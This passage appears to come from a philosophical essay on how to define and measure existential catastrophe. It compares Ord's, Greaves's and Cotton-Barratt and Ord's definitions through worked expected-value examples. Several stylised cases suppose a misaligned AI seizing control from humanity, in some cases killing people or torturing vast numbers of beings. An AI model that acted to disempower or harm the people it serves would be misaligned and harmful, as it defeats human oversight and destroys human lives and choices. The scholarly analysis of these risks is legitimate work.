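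The other objection, which does not depend on exotic physics, concerns a world dictatorship like the one Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagined, with a slight chance of escape. Greaves puts that chance at about 1% and calls this a dictatorship with a narrow escape hatch. In the best future still possible, a revolution succeeds, and that future may be nearly as good as the best one possible before the takeover. Measured by the best possible future, humanity has kept almost all its potential. Yet such a small chance of escape hardly seems enough to stop the dictatorship from being an existential catastrophe.

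Suppose freedom is worth 100, permanent dictatorship is worth nothing, and the regime leaves a 1% chance of freedom. The expected value of the future is then 0.01 × 100 = 1. Someone who had been confident of freedom would have lost 99% of the value they expected, even though the best possible future is still worth 100. Ord evidently counts such cases as existential catastrophes, because he says that an existential catastrophe can leave "some remote chance of recovery". That remark is hard to reconcile with measuring potential by the best future still possible, although his talk of open futures suggests that measure.

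Greaves says Ord also considers a subtler proposal, which defines humanity's potential as the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. This definition accounts for bad luck but not for bad behaviour. Greaves rejects it because bad behaviour is what makes many of these scenarios catastrophic. A dictator is part of humanity, so if everyone acted as well as possible, the dictator would resign and free the prisoners. The definition would therefore assign high potential to a world under permanent tyranny.

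The proposal correctly implies that survivors of a takeover by an amoral AI have low potential, because the AI is an obstacle, like a change in the climate, that they may be unable to remove however well they behave. But if the AI is a moral agent, and so part of humanity in Ord's sense, we have to assume that it too will act as well as it can. Strangely, even CRUEL TAKEOVER would then leave our potential intact, because the torturer could always stop. Maheshwari's doubts about treating humanity as a single agent also apply here, since humanity has no procedure for making decisions as a group and it is unclear who is supposed to follow the best course.

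That leaves expected value, with no assumption that anyone behaves well. Greaves concludes that, once we understand "potential" properly, defining existential catastrophe by loss of potential is theoretically equivalent to defining it by loss of expected value, and that "expected value" would be the less confusing term.

Her case against the alternatives is strong, but measuring potential by expected value obscures Ord's distinction between losing our potential and failing to use it. If humans kept every option open but wasted the future on harming one another, no existential catastrophe in his sense would have occurred. Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of a future worth 100 and an 80% chance of squandering its time on something worth nothing, so that the expected value is 20. An AI then takes over and fixes the future at 15. This is a loss of 85% relative to the best possible future, but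 only 25% relative to the expected value. Extinction loses everything on both measures. Someone who is pessimistic about human conduct and measures potential by expected value will therefore see a larger difference between this takeover and extinction than Ord's language of soaring possibilities would suggest.

### How much has to go

Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague. He requires only that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains", but these two conditions are not quite equivalent. A 60% loss meets the first but not the second, because 40% is not very little. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* proposes inserting the words "the vast majority" into his definition and classifying smaller lasting losses as "non-existential trajectory changes", adding that "non-existential" does not mean unimportant.

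Some readers use a much lower threshold and would call a loss of 10% of the future's value an existential catastrophe, though not a loss of 0.1%. They find it odd not to count an event that destroys 40% of that value, and they find it more useful to distinguish a 40% loss from a 0.4% loss than a 90% loss from a 40% loss. Others regard a future with 90% of the possible value as close to a triumph.

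The low bar clearly misreads Ord. It also conflicts with Bostrom, whose flawed realisations achieve only a small part of what was possible, and the word "existential" leads people to expect something about as bad as extinction. The best argument for the low bar is that the stakes are so large that losing a tenth of them would be worse than any loss in history. That argument fails because if absolute size were what mattered, trivial delays would qualify too. Ord says that the relative loss is what matters. *The Precipice* notes that the expansion of space carries whole galaxies out of our reach every year, but this is only about one part in five billion of the total.

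The dispute over the threshold matters for the version of RICH TAKEOVER worth 80 out of 100. Even if the AI counts as humanity, the 20% loss is an existential catastrophe for those who set the threshold at 10%, but not for Ord. The dispute wouldn't matter if every AI takeover destroyed at least 98% of the future's value, because everyone's threshold would then give the same answer.

*Sequence summary*, a forum post about the vocabulary of existential risk, objects to counting low-value survival as an existential catastrophe. Under such a definition, we would have to call a civilisation's history an existential catastrophe if its people had much less welfare than we had imagined, even if it settled the stars and lasted until the end of the universe. This is a reasonable complaint about the word "existential", but a definition that excluded every surviving civilisation would also exclude the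 permanent dictatorship.

### The six cases

The verdicts below use expected value as the measure of potential, along with Ord's high threshold. The last two columns differ only where an AI is in charge.

| Case | Form | If the AI counts as humanity | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTEROID | Extinction | Yes | Yes |
| PANDEMIC | Extinction | Yes | Yes |
| EMPTY TAKEOVER | Extinction or dystopia | Yes | Yes |
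| RESERVE TAKEOVER | Dystopia or none | Only if the AI's civilisation realises very little of what was possible | Yes |
| RICH TAKEOVER | Extinction, dystopia or none | Only if very little of the possible value remains | Yes, unless the beings it creates count as humanity |
| CRUEL TAKEOVER | Dystopia, or extinction if no humans survive | Yes | Yes |

The answer for EMPTY TAKEOVER is the same in both columns, assuming that a future without experiences is worth little. Ord seems to share this assumption, given his example of unfeeling machines.

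In RESERVE TAKEOVER, the beings that give "humanity" its place in Ord's definition are still alive and may still be debating ethics, but they can no longer act on their conclusions outside the reserve. If the AI is not one of them, this is a catastrophe even if they are comfortable, because a pleasant life on a reserve is a tiny part of what they could have achieved. The "decent outcome" that Maheshwari mentions would require an AI that gave them much more than that.

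## The definition by loss of expected value

Five years before *The Precipice*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value", where value is whatever we care about and want in the world. Their definition doesn't rely on the idea of potential, and it puts extinction and AI takeover on the same scale. We can judge a takeover by how much worse the future looks once it has happened, without deciding whether it is more like extinction or a dystopia.

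### Two dictatorships

Cotton-Barratt and Ord reached this definition through two examples. In Example A, a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, leaving no chance of escape. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano erupts, its ash makes it impossible to grow food for decades, and the last humans die. If only extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, then the eruption was the catastrophe. But the regime had already done most of the damage, and humanity would eventually have gone extinct anyway. Bostrom's definition handles this case well, because the regime permanently destroyed humanity's potential when it took power.

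In Example B, a slight chance of escape remains, so it is unclear whether the regime meets Bostrom's condition of permanence. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential comes in degrees. In the earlier example, where a 1% chance of freedom remains, the takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 1, which makes it an existential catastrophe when it happens, whatever comes later. If the last chance of escape then disappears, expected value falls from 1 to 0, which is a second existential catastrophe.

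The second event destroys 100% of the remaining value, while the first destroys only 99%. But the first destroys 99 points of value and the second destroys one, so fractions are a poor way to rank events that start from different levels. The same problem could arise in RESERVE TAKEOVER, where AI rules and keeps some humans alive, if the captives begin with a small chance of regaining control and later lose it. The takeover and the later loss would both qualify as existential catastrophes, but anyone who could prevent only one should prevent the takeover.

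A gradual takeover creates the opposite problem. If humans give up control in three steps, each of which removes 40% of the remaining expected value, that value falls from 100 to 60, then 36, then about 22. No single step removes half of the value that remained before it, but together they remove 78%. We can avoid this problem by treating the whole process as one event, but the definition contains no rule for where one event ends and the next begins.

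### Existential hope

Escaping the regime in Example B would raise expected value from 1 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly increases expected value an "existential eucatastrophe", after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. They use "existential hope" for the chance of such an event. The origin of life was probably an existential eucatastrophe, and the rise of intelligence may have been another, insofar as it was not inevitable. Greaves suggests the industrial revolution as another example, and lists the settlement of space and "friendly" advanced AI among possible future ones.

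Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that Bostrom's definition compares us with the greatest potential we could reach, so failing to achieve a eucatastrophe counts as a catastrophe. They find it more natural to think in terms of events. For example, if life never arises on a planet where it might have, it is clearer to say that the planet missed a eucatastrophe than that it underwent a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

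Greaves offers a simple model of how existential risk and existential hope are related. In it, the future is far better if some proposition is true than if it is false, and either outcome is far better than extinction. Suppose the proposition is that humans keep control of AI, and the future is worth 70 if they do and 10 if they don't. At even odds, the current expected value is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 10 = 40. Keeping control would raise it by 30 and losing control would lower it by 30, so work that makes keeping control more likely both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope.

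If humans were 95% likely to keep control, current expected value would be 67. Success would then add only 3 points, too little to count as a eucatastrophe, while a takeover would lose 57 points, or 85%. If takeover were nearly certain, success would be a eucatastrophe but takeover would no longer be a catastrophe, which is awkward for people who are sure that AI will take over.

### The formula and its benchmark

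The 2015 definition leaves open what the loss is a large fraction *of*. If we counted all the value in the universe, and distant aliens were living happily in great numbers, even total extinction on Earth might be a trivial loss. Greaves therefore counts only the value that would disappear if humanity, in her broad sense, went extinct at once and without pain. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

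E(now) − E(C) > α × [E(now) − E(X)]

Here E(now) is the current expected value of the future, E(C) is its expected value if C happened, and E(X) is its expected value if humanity went painlessly extinct immediately. The loss threshold α is a large fraction below 1. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. She doesn't mind this vagueness, since the concept is vague in the same way.

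Both sides of the formula are differences, so the scale's zero point doesn't matter. If expected value is now 40, and would be 10 after a takeover and 0 after extinction, a takeover loses 30 and extinction loses 40. Adding 1,000 to all three figures leaves both losses unchanged.

The benchmark works only if extinction would be bad. Suppose someone expects so much suffering that the future is worth −5 and extinction is worth 0. With α at 50%, the right-hand side of the formula is 0.5 × (−5 − 0) = −2.5. An event that changed nothing would be an existential catastrophe, because its loss of 0 is greater than −2.5, while extinction would not be, because its loss is −5. Greaves acknowledges that people who don't think extinction would be enormously bad will need another benchmark.

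Greaves also considers defining an existential catastrophe by the value an event actually destroys instead of the value we should expect it to destroy. We could then never be certain, at the time, that a takeover was an existential catastrophe, since it might turn out to be short-lived. Trivial acts could also qualify. In her example, you help somebody across the road, which changes who is later born and leads, a century later, to a permanent dictatorship. She finds it a little strange to call your good deed a catastrophe, but she doesn't think this refutes the definition.

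The choice between actual and expected value changes what the probability of an existential catastrophe means. For example, a takeover might have a one-in-eight chance of producing a civilisation worth 80 and a seven-in-eight chance of producing nothing of value, which gives it an expected value of 10. If we go by actual value, there is a seven-in-eight chance that the takeover is an existential catastrophe. Expected value already includes the good outcome in the average, so under that definition the takeover either qualifies or doesn't, depending on α and on what we could expect beforehand.

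### Bad news and bad events

An existential catastrophe has to *bring about* a loss of expected value, and Greaves devotes much of her paper to what this means. Checking whether people's expectations fall could miss some catastrophes, because after extinction nobody is left to have expectations, and a regime or an AI might take permanent control without anyone realising that the control was permanent.

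It is better to compare our expectations now with those we ought to have assuming the event occurs. Greaves tests this on a case she calls Secret Lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world, life becomes grim, and a resistance movement forms. Only the regime's inner circle knows that its AI technology has made its rule permanent, so everyone else can reasonably keep hoping. Later, humanity discovers that the regime's rule is permanent.

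The discovery creates a problem for this definition. Suppose that, before it, the evidence indicated an 80% chance that the resistance would win a future worth 50 and a 20% chance that the regime was permanent and the future worthless. Expected value was then 0.8 × 50 = 40. After the discovery, the regime is almost certainly permanent, and expected value is close to 0. The *discovery* therefore seems to have eliminated nearly 100% of the future's expected value, although it only informed people of a disaster that had already happened.

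Greaves solves this by asking how the future would go if the event occurred, holding fixed whatever the event does not affect. Convincing evidence that a regime is permanent does not affect whether the regime can fall, so if it came out in a world where the regime could fall, it would be misleading. The chance that the resistance can win is still 80%, so expected value stays at 40 and the discovery is not a catastrophe. This method is called counterfactual imaging, and the earlier one is called conditioning. Philosophers use the same distinction to separate actions that cause good results from actions that are merely signs of them.

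Greaves admits that we could call the discovery a catastrophe without much harm. Doing so probably wouldn't lead anyone to waste resources on preventing it, because we can't make bad news less likely without also making good news less likely. Still, her solution removes an objection that Carlsmith (2022) raised against definitions by expected value in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He noted that under such definitions, learning that the universe is much smaller than we thought could count as an existential catastrophe. With imaging it does not, because the news doesn't make the universe any smaller. Likewise, if we discovered that a misaligned AI had secretly taken control last year, the catastrophe would be the takeover, not the discovery.

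The definition also depends on which kind of probability is used. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind. But if physics is deterministic, whatever happens always had a probability of 1, and no event ever changes expected value. Greaves considers using the coarser chances that people talk about in politics and history, such as President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of all-out nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and even. Such estimates make sense even in a deterministic world, but it is unclear which level of description to use. She leans towards evidential probabilities, which measure how strongly the available evidence supports each outcome. These can differ from anyone's actual confidence, so a person becoming more pessimistic about humanity's future is not in itself an existential catastrophe.

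Evidential probabilities have a drawback for catastrophes that have already happened. Suppose a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone knew it. By 2023 the evidence includes the takeover, so assuming that it happened does not lower expected value. Greaves's most direct answer is to judge the takeover by the evidence people had before it.

### Permanence

Greaves's preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent. She defends this condition with a deliberately unrealistic case in which a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, more than we expect to live after 2200, all of whom endure unrelieved torture. The victims leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and everything returns to normal after 2200. With enough victims, this could reduce expected value as much as extinction would. Without the permanence condition, it would therefore be an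 existential catastrophe, even though civilisation went on as before.

The condition is optional, and Greaves describes it as a way of directing attention to the cases that most worry people, in which things stay bad. It would exclude a version of CRUEL TAKEOVER in which the AI tortured vast numbers of beings, broke down after fifty years and left humans free to rebuild. That might be the worst thing that ever happened, and worse than extinction in total value, but under this condition it would not be an existential catastrophe.

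Requiring the loss to be permanent may also bring back the puzzle of Example B. If expected value has to stay low forever, an escape after 500 years would mean that the takeover had never been an existential catastrophe. We can avoid this by applying the condition to what we should expect at the time of the takeover. A regime with only a 1% chance of falling lowers the expected welfare of every later century, and a later escape doesn't change that. In the sadist's case, by contrast, expected welfare after 2200 never fell.

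### Which takeovers qualify

On a scale where 0 is total extinction with nothing to follow and 100 is the best future we could reach, current expected value might be 40. If RESERVE TAKEOVER has a residual value of 10, it loses 30 of the 40 points, or 75%. It is then an existential catastrophe if the threshold α is 50%, but not if α is 90%. If CRUEL TAKEOVER has a residual value of −20, it loses 60 points, or 150%, because the future it leaves is worse than total extinction. It is then an existential catastrophe whichever threshold we use.

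A pessimist might put current expected value at only 12 and agree that RESERVE TAKEOVER would leave 10. The takeover then loses 2 points out of 12, or about 17%, which is far below either threshold. But if the AI's control is so secure that 10 is also the best future still reachable, the takeover has removed 90% of the value of the best future, for optimists and pessimists alike.

The table shows the formula's results for all six cases. These results assume that a future without experiences is worth nothing, and that the civilisation in RICH TAKEOVER is worth 80. For PANDEMIC, they assume a 5% chance that another species evolves and does as well as we would have done. The two α columns use a current expected value of 40.

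| Case | Residual value | Loss from 40 | Qualifies at α = 50%? | Qualifies at α = 90%? | Loss from 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTEROID | 0 | 100% | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| PANDEMIC | 5% of current expected value | 95% | Yes | Yes | 95% |
| EMPTY TAKEOVER | 0 | 100% | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| RESERVE TAKEOVER | 10 | 75% | Yes | No | 17% |
| RICH TAKEOVER | 80 | None; value doubles | No | No | None; value rises more than sixfold |
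| CRUEL TAKEOVER | −20 | 150% | Yes | Yes | 267% |

Greaves defines an existential eucatastrophe as an event that increases expected value by an amount comparable to or greater than the existing expected value of humanity's future. RICH TAKEOVER meets this definition even though the AI kills eight billion people before building a civilisation worth 80, because the figure of 80 already takes the deaths into account. Readers who think this refutes the definition would have a similar objection to Ord's, under which the worst crime in history also need not be an existential catastrophe.

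### Comparing catastrophes by size

On this definition, total extinction loses 100% of expected value, provided that value was positive. The loss from an AI takeover depends on how much value the remaining future has. If expected value was 40 beforehand, a takeover counts as an existential catastrophe at α = 50% if the remaining value is below 20, and at α = 90% only if it is below 4. The definition therefore treats takeover and total extinction as equally bad only when the takeover leaves a future worth about nothing.

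At α = 50%, CRUEL TAKEOVER, EMPTY TAKEOVER and RESERVE TAKEOVER are all existential catastrophes, although their residual values are −20, 0 and 10. The 30-point gap between CRUEL TAKEOVER and RESERVE TAKEOVER is as large as the whole loss from RESERVE TAKEOVER. The threshold hides this gap, as any yes-or-no label would, so the definition's advantage lies in calculating the loss before applying the threshold.

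Optimists and pessimists who agree about residual values will rank these outcomes in the same order. If CRUEL TAKEOVER leaves −20 and ASTEROID leaves 0, CRUEL TAKEOVER is worse by 20 points whether the expected value beforehand was 40 or 12. The starting value affects only which events count as existential catastrophes.

Losses too small to count as existential catastrophes can also matter. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a case in which governments can remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism by forming a strong world government, whose authoritarian control would make the future 5% less valuable at all later times. If the future's expected value is 40 with the 1% risk included, it would be about 40.4 without the risk. The world government would remove the risk but lower that value by 5%, to about 38.4. The governments would therefore be wrong to form it, even though nobody would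 call a 4% loss of expected value an existential catastrophe.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as "a family of endpoints" rather than a linear scale of damage. The endpoints are biological extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, and we are safe only if we avoid all three. A large, healthy population could be powerless forever, while the survivors of a disaster that killed enormous numbers of people might still recover.

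That is a good argument against ranking catastrophes by the number of deaths, but expected value can easily be lower for the healthy, powerless population than for the few survivors who rebuild. One advantage of the list of endpoints is that we can apply it without first agreeing on what makes a future good. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves in correspondence that a purely descriptive definition might have some advantages, and she notes that scientists often avoid explicit value judgments. She was not convinced that this favours such a definition, because scientists can study particular scenarios descriptively even if the general concept is evaluative. We also can't use a descriptive list to determine how bad its items are compared with one another, which we need to know if we can't work on all of them.

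### Pessimism and the verdict on takeover

Pessimism about humanity can make an AI takeover a smaller proportional loss, but it doesn't do this for every catastrophe. Suppose a nuclear war would halve humanity's chance of a good future. The future's expected value would fall from 40 to 20 by an optimist's estimate and from 12 to 6 by a pessimist's, a 50% loss for both. The pessimism cancels out because the pessimist has the same low opinion of the survivors as of everyone else. After a takeover, the value that remains depends mostly on what the AI does. Someone can think poorly of humans without thinking any worse of the AI, and so expect less value without a takeover but just as much after one.

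A good reason to accept this result is that if humans would probably waste the future or destroy themselves in some other way, preventing a takeover gains less than we might have hoped. The philosophy paper *High risk, low reward* similarly argues that, across a range of assumptions, pessimism about existential risk makes reducing it significantly *less* valuable, contrary to what many people assume. A definition that made takeover equally catastrophic for everyone would obscure this point, since someone who expects 12 from humans and 10 from the AI has only 2 points at stake.

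But a person can also arrive at 12 because they expect takeover. In the model where the future is worth 70 if humans keep control and 10 if they lose it, someone who gives humans a one-in-thirty chance of keeping control calculates a current expected value of 70/30 + 10 × 29/30 = 12. This person thinks well of humanity and regards takeover as a terrible loss, yet by the formula takeover loses only 17% of expected value, because they already expect it to happen. The more likely someone thinks takeover is, the smaller this loss becomes, so people who think it likely enough must conclude that it wouldn't be an existential catastrophe.

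We can repair this defect by comparing the future with the takeover to the future without it. For the person who expects to lose control, the comparison is between 10 and 70, a loss of 86%. For someone who thinks takeover unlikely but has little hope for humans, the comparison is still between 10 and roughly 12. The loss then depends on how pessimistic someone is about humans, but no longer on how likely they think a takeover is.

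A problem of communication remains. Two people can agree about everything an AI would do after taking over and still disagree about whether the takeover would be an existential catastrophe, because one has more faith in humans. Greaves says in a footnote that if the same evidence permits different rational degrees of confidence, unaligned AI takeover could be an existential catastrophe relative to some of those degrees and not others. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, says that even our current risk of premature extinction is extremely hard to estimate. On some assumptions it is already high enough to make the expected value of the future low. Arepo still wants people to talk about expected value, because categories such as "unrecoverable" hide the same uncertainty.

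Carlsmith objected that a definition by expected value needs explicit premises about how good the future currently looks. He chose a looser definition, on which an existential catastrophe drastically reduces the value of the paths along which human civilisation could realistically develop. He was 95% confident that the permanent and unintentional disempowerment of nearly all humans would be one, though he said he hadn't thought about this very much. On Greaves's definition, the other 5% would have to express doubt about what the evidence supports, because the expected value already includes the chance that the AI turns out to be benevolent. Carlsmith saw this difficulty too, and suggested that such a probability might refer to what he would conclude after six months of thought.

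A fixed threshold removes part of the problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse 2025) calls a development a "grand challenge" if decisions about how to handle it change expected value by at least 0.1% of the gap between immediate painless extinction and the best outcome, in which everyone is perfectly motivated by morality and works together. On the scale used here, the threshold is 0.1 points, however hopeful we are. A decision that settled whether RESERVE TAKEOVER happened would make a difference of about 30 points if humans could otherwise expect 40, and about 2 points if they could expect 12. Both figures are far above the threshold, but the size of the loss still depends on how much value we expected.

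That difference is an advantage of the definition when deciding what to do, since the optimist has more reason to prevent the takeover, but it is inconvenient in a term that people use to compare forecasts and name a field of research. The simplest remedy is to state both the value we expect if humans keep control and the value we expect if they lose it. A reader with a different opinion of humanity can then replace the first number without reconsidering the second.

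## What value could remain after extinction and after takeover

To compare extinction with takeover, we need to estimate the residual value of each, meaning the expected value of the future once it has happened. ASTEROID scored zero in the earlier calculations because the case stipulates that no intelligent life evolves on Earth again, and because the calculations ignored anyone living elsewhere. A real extinction might leave more value than that, since another species could build a civilisation here, or aliens could use the stars that we would have used.

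### Another intelligent species on Earth

A successor species would have to appear before the brightening Sun makes the Earth significantly less habitable, in about 500 million years. One commenter on *Not all x-risk is the same*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that sorts catastrophes by how much life they destroy, doubted that this would be long enough if large mammals had fared as badly as the dinosaurs did. The commenter also wondered whether a later species would find enough accessible fossil fuel to develop a technological civilisation.

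The history of the dinosaurs offers some hope that intelligent life could evolve again after human extinction. They died out 66 million years ago, and humans evolved from small mammals that survived. There is time for about seven more intervals of that length, and evolution would start with complex animals instead of bacteria. But life has existed for roughly four billion years, and only one lineage has developed advanced technology. Our existence is weak evidence about the odds, because anyone asking the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rarely that happens.

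In a simple model, the chance that another species with our abilities would evolve depends heavily on the average wait. If such species appeared at random, once every 500 million years on average, the chance of at least one in the next 500 million years would be 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%. With an average wait of ten billion years, the chance would be 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 5%. Mogensen's doubts that another technological culture would arise fit the second figure better.

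PANDEMIC probably leaves a better chance of a successor to humanity than a large impact would. A disease that kills only humans spares chimpanzees, whose ancestors separated from ours less than ten million years ago, and other clever animals such as elephants and crows. The impact that ended the dinosaurs killed nearly every land animal heavier than about 25 kilograms. A similar one today would set evolution back much further and leave less time for a successor to evolve. ASTEROID is worse still because it rules out a successor altogether.

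Suppose the chance of a successor is 30% after the disease and 5% after an ordinary large impact. Suppose also that our future is worth 40 and a successor's would be worth half as much, or 20. The expected value that remains is then 0.3 × 20 = 6 after the disease and 0.05 × 20 = 1 after the impact. The same number of people die in both cases, but the remaining value differs by 5, an eighth of what our future was worth.

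A long delay before the successor appears would matter little. At one part in five billion a year, the expansion of space would remove only about 2% of the reachable galaxies over 100 million years. What the successor would do with the rest matters more. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, say we can only guess whether another civilisation would be more or less compassionate than ours. They still expect its values to overlap less with those we would hold after careful reflection, because those probably depend on human culture and the structure of human brains. The overlap should be greater for the descendants of chimpanzees than for the descendants of octopuses. But any successor would also face dangers like ours, including that of building a misaligned AI.

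If no successor ever appears, wild animals still remain after PANDEMIC. In *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, the value of preventing extinction depends on whether nature survives us. If wild animals suffer more than they enjoy life, and this would otherwise continue, the end of all life could be an improvement, but the end of humans alone would remove the only species that might help. Brauner and Grosse-Holz count about 10,000 wild vertebrates and at least 100 million insects and spiders for every human. They suspect that the total welfare of wild animals is negative, because most animals of the smaller species die soon after birth. If nobody replaces us, 500 million years of such life on one planet could put the residual value of PANDEMIC below zero, though only slightly on a scale that includes the settlement of other galaxies.

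### Aliens and the space we would have used

The economist Robin Hanson models what he calls "grabby" civilisations, which expand quickly and take over the space they reach. Humans seem to have arrived very early in the history of the universe. In *What Is At Stake?*, Hanson explains this by proposing that grabby aliens will control the entire universe within a billion years, so a species like ours had to appear before then, if at all. We don't see them because they expand at a large fraction of the speed of light, so the light from their territory reaches a planet only shortly before they do.

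On this model, aliens will eventually colonise our corner of the universe if humanity doesn't expand. *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* cites Hanson and a later estimate by Cook for this conclusion. Hanson uses the model to criticise the common assumption that all future value depends on what we do now.

We appear to have arrived early mainly because small stars will burn for trillions of years after the Sun dies. If planets around those stars cannot support advanced life, our arrival time needs no special explanation, and the case for a deadline is much weaker.

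In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares gives subjective odds for what aliens would do with the future if they had superintelligent AI on their side. He sorts outcomes into seven categories, three of them better than "meh". His odds come to about 46% for one of those three, 49% for a "meh" future with or without consciousness, and 5% for a weak dystopia. If these guesses are right, human extinction would still be a very large loss, but much smaller than if the stars stayed empty.

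If others would settle space in our place, extinction can also look worse. Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagine Ana, who expects human settlement of space to do more harm than good, and Chris, who expects the reverse. If Ana values human settlement at −10 and settlement by others at −15, and thinks there is an even chance that others will come if we vanish, extinction has an expected value of −7.5. Human survival is then only 2.5 points worse than extinction, rather than the 10 it would be if nobody replaced us. If others were certain to come, she should want humans to survive. Chris's case for preventing extinction is weaker if the replacements would be good and stronger if they would be bad.

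### Whose value counts as lost

If aliens or a future species could replace humanity, an existential catastrophe could mean a loss to humanity or a loss to the universe. Michael Aird, writing for Convergence Analysis, an existential risk research group, considers defining it as the destruction of the long-term potential for value in the *universe*. Under that definition, the end of humanity might not qualify if others would create enough value in our part of the universe. The answer would depend on facts about aliens and future species that we may never learn.

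Aird finds this strange and keeps Ord's baseline, the potential of humanity or its descendants to bring about whatever is valuable. He accepts that this baseline also has an odd implication, which is that an existential catastrophe might not be overwhelmingly bad, or bad at all, because others could use our resources well. The catastrophe could also be worse than we would naively think if others would use those resources to do harm.

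He prefers "humanity or its descendants" to Bostrom's "Earth-originating intelligent life" for a similar reason. Humans might leave Earth while it was still habitable, and an unrelated intelligent species might later evolve here. Bostrom's phrase would include that species, although its achievements would not be ours.

Greaves's benchmark counts what aliens would do in our part of the universe if we were gone, but leaves out what they do on their own worlds. Suppose our future is worth 40 points, aliens elsewhere will produce 1,000 whatever happens to us, and they would produce another 10 with our share of the stars if we disappeared. The total is 1,040 if we survive and 1,010 if we don't. The 1,000 cancels out, so our survival adds 30 points, which is our 40 minus the 10 aliens would have produced in our place.

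This lets us separate the two baselines. Humanity has lost its whole future, worth 40, but the universe is only 30 points worse off. An impartial comparison of catastrophes needs the second figure.

Aird thinks that in practice the possibility of unrelated moral agents should not substantially affect how much we value reducing existential risk, because such agents may not exist, we don't know whether they would do good or harm, and other considerations seem far more relevant to our decisions. This argument is reasonable for existential risk as a whole, but less convincing when we compare takeover with extinction, because an AI that expands may prevent the rise of successors that extinction would leave room for.

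### Whether the AIs would be conscious

If value depends on experience, nothing good remains after a takeover unless the AIs, or beings they create or keep alive, are conscious. In Tremlett's symposium, Colbourn expected a single, unconscious AI, while MacAskill was at least 80% confident that there would be many conscious ones.

Colbourn expected a single AI because the first one to improve itself could do decades' worth of thinking and preparation before a rival a few hours behind had started. Another participant doubted that the leader could fit the equivalent of about 100 million years of human research into those hours. The number of AIs matters here because a single mind, however rich its inner life, contributes very little experience unless it makes others.

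One participant raised a different objection to MacAskill, that systems without consciousness might be simpler to build and more useful, so builders would have little reason to produce anything else. The participant added that the answer would change if much greater intelligence required consciousness, but saw no obvious reason to think it does. Colbourn allowed that an AI might find a way to upload itself into biological tissue. Someone replying to Moorhouse's argument from octopuses suggested that consciousness probably comes in degrees, and that even the simple worm from which humans and octopuses descend may have had a little.

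The 80% is a personal estimate, and nobody in the exchange had a test that could settle the matter. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, gives a fuller case for a high figure in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024). He observes that most theories of consciousness give little weight to anything unique to biology. Global workspace theory, for example, explains consciousness by how a system makes information available to its many parts, which a machine could also do. He adds that AIs trained to act in complicated physical surroundings would face constraints like those animals faced, so the pressure towards consciousness might be equally strong.

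Even if we were certain that AIs would be conscious after a takeover, we would not know whether their future would be good. Suppose a takeover has an 80% chance of leaving conscious AIs, and a future without them is worth 0. If the conscious AIs' future would be worth 10, the expected residual value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it would be worth −10, the expected residual value is −8. Greater confidence in AI consciousness therefore moves the expected value further from zero, whether it is positive or negative.

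MacAskill's high figure is also compatible with a very low value for takeover. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) describes a prevailing approach to improving the future as trying to avoid "roughly zero-value" futures, and gives human extinction and misaligned AI takeover as examples. A galaxy of conscious machines could have close to zero value compared with the best future if the machines' lives were drab, or if they left nearly all the available resources unused.

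### Yudkowsky and the fragility of value

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known argument that a takeover would leave almost nothing of value. *Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) holds that a worthwhile future requires "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals", where metamorals are the standards by which we revise our morals.

Yudkowsky argues for this by taking a mind with nearly all our values and removing one. Without our dislike of boredom, it might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Without the idea that feelings should be about something real, it might spend eternity feeling that it had made discoveries and helped friends while doing neither. If it cared about discovery but not about experience, it might make real discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy, though he wasn't certain that such a mind is possible. He concludes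 that some single omissions, though not all, are enough to ruin everything.

Yudkowsky argues that a mind could succeed without valuing novelty, as long as it explored efficiently by trying alternatives until it found a good one and then repeating that one. A superintelligence also would not come to see its goals as worthless and replace them, because it would judge any replacement by the goals it already had. An AI that wants paperclips, for example, would make whatever choice led to the most paperclips. Good things come about because somebody who values them works to create them, and after a takeover nobody with any power would do that work.

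Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy full of beings who looked nothing like us and whose pleasures we couldn't understand. He thinks we would get such a galaxy if our values survived, because the wish for a varied and surprising future is itself a human value.

His examples don't all support the same conclusion. The first two futures may be full of pleasure, and someone who thinks only pleasure and suffering matter would rank an endless replay of the best possible experience among the best futures. Only the third contains no experience. The case for near-zero value is therefore strong if the AI pursues paperclips and neither feels anything nor makes anything that can. It is much weaker if the AI has most of our values with one piece missing, unless we already believe the missing piece is essential.

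The argument also applies to futures that humans control, because people disagree about how much novelty, truth and wild nature are worth. If a small error in values can destroy nearly everything of value, a future run by other people could also be nearly worthless by your standards. Humans share most of the traits in Yudkowsky's examples, including boredom, so he can still expect more from us than from an AI. But anyone who relies on extreme fragility should also expect less value from a future under human control.

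Soares takes a similar position. If an AI is misaligned, he considers an unconscious "meh" future nine times as likely as a conscious one. He gives every other category, from the best utopia to the worst dystopia, a probability of less than 0.5%.

### Christiano and good successors

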